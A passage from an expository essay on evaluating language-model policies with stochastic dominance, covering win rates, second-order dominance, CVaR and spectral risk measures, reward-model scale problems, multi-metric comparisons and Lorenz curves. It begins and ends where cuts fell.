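The prompts may also come from different people. If three customers each send a different one every day, replacing X with Y makes two of them worse off. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) describes a similar problem in clinical trials. A patient wants to know whether a treatment is more likely to leave them better or worse off, but the usual statistic compares them with a different patient. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) warns that comparing random pairs can favour a treatment that helps only a minority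 of patients. Y likewise wins 67% of comparisons between random draws but improves the outcome on only one prompt in three.

The mix of prompts may also change after deployment. If prompt 1 made up 10% of requests and the other two 45% each, X's mean would be 2.35 and Y's 1.75, so Y would no longer dominate.

When any of these problems is serious, evaluators should compare the policies prompt by prompt. The paired win rate alone isn't enough, because it ignores the size of the differences. In the example with 100 prompts, it would count the prompt on which X scores 1 and Y scores 100.1 as just one win for Y. It is more informative to sample several responses to each prompt and test whether one policy dominates the other on every prompt separately. If Y does, its paired win rate is at least 50% on each prompt. Y also dominates in the pooled scores, because a pooled CDF is a weighted average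 of the CDFs for the individual prompts. This is true for any weights, so Y would still dominate if the mix of prompts changed.

Few pairs of policies will pass such a strict test on hundreds of prompts. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* suggests a compromise for medicine: comparing patients who share relevant characteristics. The equivalent for language models would be to group prompts by subject, difficulty or kind of user, and look for dominance within each group. The prompts in a group still have to be interchangeable, so questions about drug doses shouldn't be grouped with requests for limericks.

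## Second-order dominance and the average of the worst outcomes

First-order dominance can't rank S and R, because people who all prefer higher scores can disagree about which is better. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among those who are risk-averse, meaning that each additional point is worth no more to them than the one before. For such a person, going from 6 to 7 adds at most as much as going from 0 to 1. A utility function with this property is called concave. A straight line counts as concave, so the definition also covers people who are indifferent to risk and want the highest mean.

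Policy Y dominates policy X at second order if E[u(Y)] ≥ E[u(X)] for every increasing concave utility function u. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because if everyone who prefers higher scores finds Y at least as good as X, then so do the risk-averse people among them.

### Checking the order with two curves

Nobody can test every concave function, but either of two curves is enough. One is the integrated CDF, the area under the CDF up to a threshold t:

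F⁽²⁾(t) = ∫₋∞ᵗ F(s) ds = E[max(t − X, 0)].

The last expression is the average amount by which scores fall short of t, counting scores above t as zero shortfall. Y dominates X if Y's average shortfall is no larger than X's at every t.

The other curve is the integrated quantile function, which adds up the scores from the worst upwards and stops at the proportion p:

F⁽⁻²⁾(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(q) dq,

where Q is the quantile function. Here Y dominates if its curve is nowhere lower. (Economists draw the same curve for incomes, adding up people instead of responses.) Dividing the curve's height by p gives the tail average, the mean score over the worst share p of outcomes. So Y dominates X if the worst 1% of Y's responses average at least as much as the worst 1% of X's, and the same is true for the worst 2%, the worst 10% and every other share up to 100%, where the tail average is the ordinary mean.

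S always scores 6, so its integrated quantile curve is the straight line 6p. R scores 0 with probability 0.2 and 7 otherwise, so its curve stays at zero until p = 0.2 and then follows 7(p − 0.2).

| Worst share p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for S | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Curve for R | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Tail average of S | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
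| Tail average of R | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.25 | 5.6 |

R's curve is steeper than S's after p = 0.2, but by then it is 1.2 below S's, and it recovers only 0.8 of that by p = 1. S therefore dominates R at second order. The integrated CDFs give the same result. At a threshold of 6, S has no shortfall and R has an average shortfall of 1.2. At 7, the average shortfall is 1 for S and 1.4 for R, and the gap stays at 0.4 for higher thresholds.

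So every risk-averse person should choose S, even though R wins 80% of their comparisons. S would also dominate a policy that scored 6.01 in 99.8% of cases and 0 in the rest, even though that policy would beat S 99.8% of the time. Win rates and second-order dominance can rank policies differently because a win rate uses the baseline's CDF as its utility function, which needn't be concave. When S is the baseline, that function is a single jump at 6. If the baseline's scores were instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, the utility of a score x would be x/10, and S would have a win rate of 60%, compared with 56% for R.

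The second-order comparison can also separate real models whose quantile curves cross. Nitsure and colleagues found no clear ordering when they plotted the quantiles of their language models' combined scores, but the tail averages ranked the models more clearly.

### Why all risk-averse people agree

The proof considers someone who values every point up to a cap t equally and doesn't care about points above it, so their utility function is min(x, t). This function is increasing and concave, and its expected value is t minus the average shortfall below t, or t − F⁽²⁾(t). If such a person prefers Y to X whatever the cap, then Y's integrated CDF is nowhere higher than X's.

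For the converse, we can build other concave utility functions out of capped ones. For example, 2·min(x, 4) + min(x, 7) rises by 3 for each point up to 4, by 1 for each point from 4 to 7, and not at all after that. Any increasing concave function on a bounded scale is a constant plus a sum of capped functions with positive weights, or a limit of such sums. If Y does at least as well as X under every capped function, it also does at least as well under every such sum.

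The link between the two curves is less obvious. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, show that each curve determines the other through

F⁽⁻²⁾(p) = maxₜ [ pt − F⁽²⁾(t) ].

For R at p = 0.5, the maximum is at t = 7 and equals 3.5 − 1.4 = 2.1, as in the table. If Y's integrated CDF is nowhere higher than X's, then the expression in brackets is at least as large for Y as for X at every t, and so is its maximum. The same argument works in the other direction.

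The order is also useful for people who don't maximize expected utility. Rank-dependent utility is a theory of choice in which people reweight probabilities as well as valuing outcomes. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) explains that, in this theory, someone who respects the order must have a concave utility function and a convex weighting function. The convex weighting in effect gives bad outcomes extra weight.

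### Spreading scores around the same mean

Second-order dominance has a more concrete interpretation when two policies have the same mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked what it means for one random quantity to be more variable than another, and considered four plausible answers:

- it has the same distribution as the other quantity plus noise that averages zero whatever the other's value;
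- every risk-averse person likes it less;
- it has more weight in its tails;
- it has a higher variance.

They proved that the first three amount to the same definition and that the fourth is different.

To make the third answer precise, they defined a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. Three such spreads turn policy B's scores from the first section into policy A's, which have the same average of 6.4. B's scores are 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The first spread lowers one 5 to 4 and raises a 7 to 8. The second lowers another 5 to 3 and raises an 8 to 10. The third lowers that 3 to 2 and raises another 8 to 9. This gives A's scores of 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each spread lowers a low score and raises a higher one by the same amount, so no risk-averse person would prefer the result. B therefore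 dominates A at second order, although A wins 51.5% of their comparisons.

Because R's mean is lower than S's, turning S into R takes an extra step, in which we reduce every 6 to 5.6. We then replace each 5.6 with a gamble that yields 7 four times in five and 0 otherwise. By a classic theorem, every case of second-order dominance has this form. The worse policy's scores have the same distribution as the better policy's scores plus a random change that, for any given starting score, averages zero or less.

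Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, prove that a weaker condition is enough. The change only has to average zero or less over all starting scores up to x, for every x. Suppose a model scores 2 on half its prompts and 8 on the other half, and an update turns the 2s into 1s and the 8s into 9s. The update raises scores on the easier prompts, so it fails the classic condition. But the average change is −1 over the worse half and zero overall, so the update meets the weaker condition, and the old model dominates the updated one. An evaluator with before-and-after scores could check this by sorting the prompts by their old scores and taking a running average of the changes.

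Variance is a less reliable guide. Suppose one policy scores 2 a fifth of the time and 7 otherwise, and another scores 3 half the time and 9 otherwise. Both average 6. The first has the lower variance, 4 rather than 9, but also the lower worst score. Someone who values only the first three points would get 2.8 from the first policy and 3 from the second, so they would choose the second. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that among policies with equal means, dominance implies a lower variance, but not the reverse.

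Normal distributions are an exception. One dominates another at second order exactly when its mean is at least as high and its variance is no higher, as Guan and colleagues note. The small story-writing model that first-order dominance couldn't rank against its untrained version meets both conditions, so if the scores are normally distributed, every risk-averse person should prefer the trained version.

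### Value at risk, CVaR and spectral measures

Comparing whole curves takes a lot of work, and people who set a standard or choose among many policies usually want one number. A single-number summary is consistent with second-order dominance if it never ranks a dominated policy above the one that dominates it.

Value at risk, which banks and their regulators have used widely, is a quantile. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it for losses as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability, commonly 90%, 95% or 99%. For scores, where higher is better, it becomes the quantile function at a small p. Value at risk respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance, because a quantile takes no account of how bad the outcomes below it are. At p = 0.25, R's value at risk is 7 and S's is 6, even though the worst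 quarter of R's responses consists of zeros apart from its upper edge.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or tail value at risk, is the tail average. At p = 0.25, it is 6 for S and 1.4 for R. R's worst quarter consists of all its zeros, which make up 20% of its outcomes, and enough of its 7s to supply the other 5%. Averaging all the scores at or below R's 25% quantile, which is 7, would instead give 5.6, the mean of the whole distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev initially assumed distributions without jumps, in which no single score has positive probability, and extended the definition to general distributions in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Lists of whole-number grades always have jumps, so language-model evaluators need the extended version.

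Their 1999 paper also made CVaR much easier to optimize by showing how to find it without finding the quantile first. In terms of scores, CVaR at p is the largest value of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/p over all thresholds t, which is Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's formula divided by p. With a finite sample, the optimization often reduces to linear programming, for which fast methods exist.

CVaR at one level depends only on the outcomes in the tail, and someone has to choose the level. Spectral risk measures avoid a sharp cutoff by taking a weighted average of all the quantiles. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) calls the weights a risk aversion function. According to GlobalCapital's *Beyond VaR & Expected Shortfall*, the weights must be positive, add up to 1 and increase towards the worse outcomes. If we also allow weights that are zero or constant over some range, the mean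 and CVaR become special cases, with equal weights on all outcomes for the mean and equal weights on only the worst share p for CVaR.

The spectral measure that puts weight 2(1 − q) on the quantile at q equals the expected value of the worse of two independent responses. For S that is 6. For R, both responses score 7 with probability 0.64, so the result is 0.64 × 7 = 4.48. Spectral measures respect second-order dominance because their weights decline from worst to best, which makes each measure a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels.

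Tail averages are the basis of a much larger class of measures. In *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, Mao and Wang (2019) studied measures that improve by a fixed amount when that amount is added to every outcome. They proved that such a measure respects second-order dominance only if it amounts to comparing tail averages with one or more benchmark curves. For AI policies, a benchmark might require an average of at least 2 over the worst 1% of responses, 4 over the worst 10% and 6 over all of them. S would meet this standard, but R would not. Such a standard is harder to check than to write, because estimating the average of the worst 1% takes a large sample.

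### Subtracting a penalty for risk

Another common approach is to subtract a penalty for risk from the mean. The obvious penalty is the standard deviation, but this can rank a policy above one that dominates it. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 5 nine times in ten and 10 the rest of the time. The second policy never does worse, so it dominates the first even at first order. Its mean is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so it gets 4 on this measure, while the first policy gets 5. The second policy ranks lower because the standard deviation penalizes variation above the mean as well as below it.

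Semideviations count only scores below the mean. The absolute semideviation is the average shortfall below the mean, E[max(μ − X, 0)]. For the second policy it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the mean minus the semideviation is 5.05, and the second policy now ranks first. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) proved that subtracting any multiple of the semideviation up to 1 respects second-order dominance. The same is true of the standard semideviation, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. The paper also showed that the limit of 1 can't be raised. In the example, subtracting twice the absolute semideviation would give 4.6 and produce the wrong ranking again. If every distribution under comparison is symmetric, subtracting any multiple of the standard deviation up to 1 also respects second-order dominance.

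The table applies these summaries to S and R.

| Summary | S | R | Always respects second-order dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Win rate against S | 50% | 80% | No |
| Value at risk, p = 0.25 | 6 | 7 | No |
| CVaR, p = 0.25 | 6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Expected worse of two responses | 6 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mean minus absolute semideviation | 6 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 6 | 2.8 | No |

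A "yes" here means that if Y dominates X, the summary will not rank X above Y. A higher value for Y doesn't prove that Y dominates. Two very different options can also tie. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare a gamble that pays 20 or −20 with equal probability with one that pays 1,000 or −1,000 with a probability of 1% each and nothing otherwise. Both have a mean of 0 and an absolute semideviation of 10, but the first dominates the second. They recommend breaking such ties by choosing the option with the smaller standard deviation, which is safe when the means are equal.

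### Whose risk aversion?

A risk-neutral person has no reason to object to a second-order dominance ranking, because the dominant policy's mean is at least as high as the other's. Only people who sometimes value an additional point more than earlier ones might object. R is the better choice for anyone who values going from 6 to 7 more than a quarter as much as going from 0 to 6. This is reasonable if a 6 is a program that almost works and a 7 is one that does.

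It also matters who bears the outcome. Mao and Wang observe that a bank is mainly responsible to its shareholders, while its regulator is responsible to taxpayers, who bear the losses that exceed the bank's capital. They think it may be unrealistic to expect risk managers to be risk-averse without enforcement. An AI developer can be in a similar position if its brilliant answers attract customers while other people suffer the consequences of its terrible ones.

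A developer also sees millions of responses, while each user sees only a few. If failures are independent, the average over a million responses is almost certain to be close to the mean, so a developer that cares only about the total has little reason to prefer B to A. The case for B then depends on how a bad response affects the person who receives it, or on the possibility that failures aren't independent, as when a single flaw affects thousands of conversations on the same day.

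Risk aversion is easiest to defend for harms. Going from a slightly wrong drug dose to a dangerous one usually matters more than going from a good explanation to an excellent one, and the person harmed can't go back and pick a different response. In creative work, users can often choose among several responses. A user who asks R for two slogans and keeps the better one gets a 7 with probability 0.96, for an average of 6.72, while S still gives them a 6. Keeping the better of two responses puts more weight on the higher quantiles, whereas a spectral risk measure puts more weight on the lower ones. This assumes that the user can tell which slogan is better and that a bad one wastes only the time it takes to read. When the same policy handles both creative tasks and tasks where errors can cause harm, it makes sense to score harm and quality separately and apply the second-order comparison to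 harm.

A committed expected-utility maximizer would raise a different objection. Cen and colleagues criticize expectations for failing to distinguish decisions that have the same expected utility but drastically different outcomes. The maximizer would reply that those decisions are equally good if the utilities are correct, because a disaster's utility already reflects how bad it is. Penalizing the disaster again for being in the tail counts it twice. Suppose A's score of 8 became a 10, raising its mean to 6.6. CVaR at 10% would still choose B, whose mean is 6.4. If the scores are true utilities, that choice loses an average of 0.2 per response without any benefit in return.

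I think this reply is right about utilities, but it applies less well to the scores evaluators have. A judge's grade of 6 doesn't measure how much good a response does, and nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 7. Second-order dominance is useful when an evaluator is confident that lower steps matter at least as much as higher ones but doesn't know how much more. An evaluator who knows the exact utility of each response should just take the average.

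## Whether the scores can carry a distributional comparison

Squaring every score keeps a 7 above a 6 but makes the steps near the top of the scale larger relative to those near the bottom. First-order dominance survives any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, so it needs only ordinal scores, like finishing positions in a race. Second-order dominance also depends on the relative sizes of the steps, so a rescaling that keeps the order can still remove it.

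### Rescaling every score

After squaring, S always scores 36, while R scores 49 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 39.2. S now has the lower mean, so it no longer dominates R at second order. R doesn't dominate S either, because its worst score is still lower. Even raising the scores to the power of 1.5 would have been enough to end S's dominance, since it gives S a mean of 14.70 and R a mean of 14.82.

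Concave rescalings of the scores, such as taking square roots, preserve second-order dominance. Anyone who is risk-averse about the square roots is also risk-averse about the original scores, so they already agreed with the ranking. Convex rescalings, such as squaring positive scores, make each extra point add more than the one before. They may not preserve dominance, because someone can be risk-averse about the new scores but risk-seeking about the old ones.

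A strictly increasing rescaling of all the scores can't reverse second-order dominance in a finite sample. If we sort each policy's scores from worst to best, the dominant policy has the higher score at the first rank where the two differ. Its score at that rank is still higher after the rescaling, so the other policy can't dominate it.

The choice of scale matters even within the Bradley–Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the original version gives each option a positive strength u and sets the probability of choosing the first option at u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Reward models output the logarithm of this strength. The two versions make identical predictions, but S dominates R only on the logarithmic scale. S always has a strength of e⁶, or about 403, which is below R's average strength of about 878.

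We can't use the standard test of a reward model to decide which scale to use. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of same-prompt pairs that the model orders correctly, with ties counting half. Any increasing rescaling leaves that share unchanged. Sun and colleagues argue that a correct ordering is enough to choose the best response, but a second-order comparison needs more than the ordering.

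The spacing of Bradley–Terry scores also depends on the model's assumption that differences between annotators' biases follow a logistic distribution. Under this assumption, the score gap behind a 99.9% preference is 3.1 times the gap behind a 90% preference. If the differences were normally distributed, the ratio would be 2.4. Neither ratio measures how much more important one improvement is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat these two improvements as equally large.

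### A separate constant for each prompt

Pooling scores from different prompts creates a more serious problem. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant c(x) to every score on prompt x doesn't change how well the scores fit the data, even if the constant differs between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

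These shifts don't affect paired win rates, which compare scores only within a prompt. They also don't affect the difference between two policies' mean rewards on the same prompts, because both means change by the average of c(x). But they do change the pooled distributions. Here are two policies that each give one response to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Sorted scores | Mean |
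|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 | 1, 4 | 2.5 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| X, with 10 added on prompt 1 | 11 | 4 | 4, 11 | 7.5 |
| Y, with 10 added on prompt 1 | 12 | 3 | 3, 12 | 7.5 |

At first Y dominates X at second order, because the means are equal and Y's scores are less spread out. After the shift, X dominates Y. The responses have not changed, each policy still wins on one prompt, and the reward model still predicts the same preferences. A much smaller shift would also have reversed the result. Adding 2 gives both policies the scores 3 and 4, and adding any more makes X dominant.

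Second-order dominance gives priority to the lowest scores, and the constants determine which prompt has them. Y is better on prompt 1 and X is better on prompt 2, so the ranking depends on which prompt has the lower scores.

A shift can also destroy first-order dominance, as adding 10 to one prompt did in the earlier three-prompt example, but can't reverse it. If Y strictly dominates X at first order, Y has the higher mean. Shifts preserve the difference in means, so X's mean stays lower and X can't dominate Y.

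The same argument shows that a shift can reverse second-order dominance only if the two means are exactly equal. If Y scored 2.1 instead of 2 on prompt 1, adding 10 would make the policies incomparable. But a ranking by tail averages could still reverse. In this example, the worse half of the outcomes would average 2.1 for Y and 1 for X before the shift, and 3 for Y and 4 for X after it.

### How real reward models score different prompts

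A trained reward model's scores for each prompt's responses have some overall level, which may be informative even though the training objective doesn't require it to be. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* using datasets in which people had rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

In the HelpSteer dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in human ratings but 45–65% of the variance in scores from 18 released reward models and judges. In its successor, HelpSteer2, they accounted for close to none of the variance in human ratings but 34–64% of the variance in scores from six reward models. Much of the shape of a pooled distribution of these scores would therefore come from prompt differences that the human raters didn't report.

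But the reward models had evidently learned something about which prompts had better responses, and the prompt levels reflected this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of the six models to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from 378 HelpSteer prompts. The selected responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

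Training on ratings can improve these levels, because shifting a prompt's scores away from the ratings by a constant increases the training error. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of small reward models to match each prompt's average rating and another set without that target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with the target selected responses rated 0.118 points higher, even though they ordered slightly fewer same-prompt pairs correctly (75.3% against 76.1%). High accuracy within prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between prompts.

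### The case for win rate

If preference data don't determine pooled distributions, perhaps evaluators should report only what the data do determine. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make this case in *Preference learning made easy*. They start from the contents of a preference dataset, which are prompts, pairs of responses and people's choices, and ask how one could use them to evaluate a policy against a baseline. They impose two conditions:

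- When the prompt and both responses are fixed, the evaluation must be an increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the policy's response.
- When we mix two policies, two sets of prompts or two baselines, the evaluation of the mixture must be the weighted average of the separate evaluations.

Only one family of measures provably meets both conditions. Each member averages h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x)) over prompts x, the policy's responses y and the baseline's responses y₀. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. If h converts it to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the result is the policy's mean reward minus the baseline's. Under that model, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every measure in the family unchanged.

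This is a strong argument for win rate. An evaluator can estimate win rate without a reward model or the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, or even that they are free of cycles. A tail average of pooled rewards relies on information that the preferences don't contain, and anyone who reports one should be able to say where that information came from.

The mixture condition is the theorem's most disputable assumption. Suppose one policy always scores 0, another always scores 10, and a third chooses between them by coin flip for each response. The averages over the worst half of their outcomes are 0, 10 and 0, but the condition requires the third to be 5. So the theorem excludes tail averages by assumption. Zhang and Ranganath justify the condition by arguing that an evaluation should weight responses by how often the policy produces them. Someone who uses a tail average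 can agree about how often each response occurs and still care more about the bad ones.

The theorem also allows dominance comparisons, because it doesn't specify the function h. We can ask whether one policy does at least as well as another for every increasing h. This is first-order dominance with each response's score replaced by its probability of being preferred to the baseline's response. Requiring this only for increasing concave h gives second-order dominance. These comparisons don't change under prompt shifts, but they measure the chance of beating a baseline, not the quality of the response. They also require a preference probability for each pair, but Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically record only one choice per pair.

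Whitfill and Slocum draw the opposite lesson from the limits of preference data. They prove that no training method that uses only people's choices between responses can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model wins on two prompts out of three with stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each, while the other wins on the third by fixing a critical medical error, which is worth 100. People's choices don't show that the third prompt matters more. The two theorems are compatible, because preference data may omit what the developer most needs to know even if win rate is the best summary of that data.

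### Fixing the scale

One remedy is to grade responses on a severity scale with a written description of each level. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a scale from 1, for essentially no negative consequences, to 7, for death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians use the World Health Organization's five classes of harm, which run from none to death. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) gives examples for particular levels, such as advice to try a saline rinse for a 1 and advice to stop taking insulin for a 5.

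These scales can support pooled first-order comparisons because a level is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. These comparisons depend on graders applying the descriptions consistently and on different harms at the same level being equally bad. A scale that puts death and financial ruin at the same level can't show an improvement from one to the other. Yuan and colleagues combined severity with likelihood, so their highest level includes both severe harm and moderate harm that is very likely. Anyone using that scale has to accept how they weighed severity against likelihood.

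Because severity levels are still ordinal, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* takes the highest severity found in a response instead of adding up the severities of its problems. Second-order comparisons can still make sense, because they require only that each step toward catastrophe matter at least as much as the one before it, not that the steps be equal. But the size of a difference between two tail averages depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

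Satisfaction ratings can also provide a common scale. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted users' reactions in real conversations into levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a reward model on 186,000 of them. On 948 test conversations, the model was better than conventional reward models at scoring well-received responses above badly received ones across different prompts. The method assumes that users complain about equally bad responses equally often, which isn't always true. The researchers had to correct cases where users objected to a justified refusal. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, the model's choices had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the other reward models.

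Evaluators could instead ask people to compare responses to different prompts, an option that Sun and colleagues support. Each comparison links the two prompts' constants. The method works only if people can make these comparisons, for example by saying whether a good limerick is better than a mediocre proof. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that if people compare responses within chat and within coding but never across the two, the scores give no basis for comparing a chat response with a coding one.

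Money is a more exact unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. One annotator valued replacing an error message with a proper explanation of data structures at 6.34, while making an adequate answer more formal and informative was valued at only 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The approach assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same and, because no money changed hands, that people would pay what they say. It also divides each annotator's answers by the standard deviation of those answers to make annotators comparable.

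Willingness to pay still doesn't determine the constants, because each answer concerns the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The answers let us compare the value of improvements on different prompts, but not determine which prompt had the worse response to begin with. A measured loss, such as the hours an engineer spends repairing a faulty program, does have a meaningful zero. An evaluator who uses such measurements assumes that they include everything that matters, but they would leave out harm to people whose losses aren't measured.

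The simplest way to remove the constants is to subtract a baseline response's score on the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. For harmlessness, they subtract the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they subtract an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the original model's responses to the prompt.

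Subtracting a baseline removes the arbitrary constants, but the result depends on which baseline is used. With the original scores for X and Y, if the baseline scores 2 on both prompts, X's differences are −1 and 2 and Y's are 0 and 1, so Y dominates at second order. If the baseline scores 0 on prompt 1 and 3 on prompt 2, X's differences are 1 and 1 and Y's are 2 and 0, so X dominates. An evaluator who uses differences assumes that falling a point short of the baseline is equally bad on every prompt, however good the baseline's response is. A policy that repeats the baseline's dangerous advice gets a difference of zero, the same as one that repeats its excellent advice. For harms, a safe refusal is therefore a better baseline than an older model.

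The stricter test of dominance on every prompt separately needs no baseline, because no shift can change its result.

### Several metrics at once

Evaluators often score each response for several qualities, such as accuracy and safety. Comparing policies on one metric at a time can hide differences in how those qualities occur together. Suppose half of policy A's responses are both accurate and safe, and the other half are neither. Half of policy B's responses are accurate but unsafe, and the other half are safe but inaccurate. The policies score the same on each metric, but only A ever gives a response that is both accurate and safe.

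Adding a response's scores lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one whose chances are 45% and 99%. The two responses' Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, but if the judgments on the two properties are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both and the second has a 45% chance. Wang and colleagues therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks responses by their chance of beating the reference on every property.

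Copula aggregation combines metrics without putting them in common units. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, separately from how each one is distributed. In the simplest version, the evaluator replaces each score with its percentile among all the models' responses on that metric, then takes the geometric mean of the percentiles. Nitsure and colleagues used this method in their language-model benchmark. Rescaling a metric doesn't change its percentiles, as long as the scores stay in the same order. But the method still determines how much a high score on one metric offsets a low score on another. A response at the 10th percentile on one metric and the 90th on another gets 0.3, the same as a response at the 30th on both. Adding models to the comparison changes the percentiles and so can change the ranking. A second-order result also describes people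 who are risk-averse about the combined percentile, which isn't the same as being risk-averse about the original scores.

The geometric mean treats the metrics as independent. An alternative, the empirical copula, scores each response by the share of all responses that score no higher than it on any metric. This accounts for how the metrics vary together, but it needs far more data because few responses are better than others on all nine metrics.

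Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, later developed a test that doesn't combine the metrics into one score. Y dominates X if we can pair their responses so that Y's is at least as good as X's on every metric in every pair. This order doesn't require anyone to decide how much accuracy to trade for safety, and it doesn't change under any increasing rescaling of a metric. But it leaves more pairs of policies incomparable.

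We can find the right matching by sorting the scores when there is one metric, but several metrics have no single sort order, so the test has to search for the matching with the smallest total violation. This is an optimal transport problem, and estimates of its solution improve slowly as the sample grows. With nine metrics, halving the error can take about 2⁹, or 512, times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues add a smoothing term that reduces this to about four times as many. The smoothed test measures how far the data are from dominance, which, unlike exact dominance, depends on the units of each metric.

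They tried the test on 12 language models with nine automatic metrics, using between 100 and 5,000 responses per model, and compared the resulting ranking with one based on ChatGPT's judgments of the same responses. Their test agreed best with ChatGPT's ranking, followed closely by the geometric mean of percentiles, while the empirical copula needed much larger samples. ChatGPT's judgments are an imperfect standard, and several of the metrics measured similarity to a reference answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

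None of these methods removes the constants for individual prompts, because each pools scores from different prompts. An evaluator whose metrics include Bradley–Terry rewards still has to fix the scale of those rewards first. Rioux and colleagues also tested only first-order dominance. They propose extending the method to people who are risk-averse about several qualities at once by using a multivariate version of the Lorenz order, which economists developed to compare income distributions.

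## Lorenz orderings and the distribution of benefit across people

A pooled outcome distribution doesn't show who received the bad responses. Suppose policy R scores 7 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. If its failures are random, every user who sends enough prompts averages about 5.6. If the failures all go to the fifth of users who write in a dialect the model handles badly, those users average 0 and everyone else averages 7. The pooled distribution is the same in both cases.

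Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by averaging each user's scores and comparing the distributions of those averages. I'll call a user's average their benefit. Estimating it takes many responses per user. With one response each, a fifth of users would score 0 in both cases, so evaluators couldn't tell bad luck from unfairness.

### Lorenz curves

Economists have a standard picture for this kind of comparison. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, traces it to a short 1905 article by Max Otto Lorenz, who was finishing a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin. The Lorenz curve lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest proportion p. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal. With Q for the quantile function and μ for the mean, the height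 of the curve is

L(p) = (1/μ) ∫₀ᵖ Q(q) dq.

Suppose a policy gives four users benefits of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The worst-off user gets 10% of the total, the worst-off two get 30% and the worst-off three get 60%. Under a policy that gives everyone 5, the shares are 25%, 50% and 75%.

Dividing by the mean is convenient for incomes because inflation and exchange rates cancel out, but for policies it discards too much. A policy that gives every user 1 has the same Lorenz curve as one that gives every user 5. The policy that gives everyone 1 also has a higher curve than one that gives four users (2, 4, 6, 8), although it would leave all four worse off. The shares also depend on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 to every benefit in (2, 4, 6, 8) would raise the worst-off user's share from 10% to 20%. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so an ordinary Lorenz curve of them means very little.

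The generalized Lorenz curve omits the division by the mean. It plots the running total of benefits, from the worst-off user upwards, divided by the number of users. This is the integrated quantile function with people in place of responses, so one policy dominates another at second order across users exactly when its curve is nowhere below the other's.

| Worst-off share of users | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
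|---|---|---|---|---|
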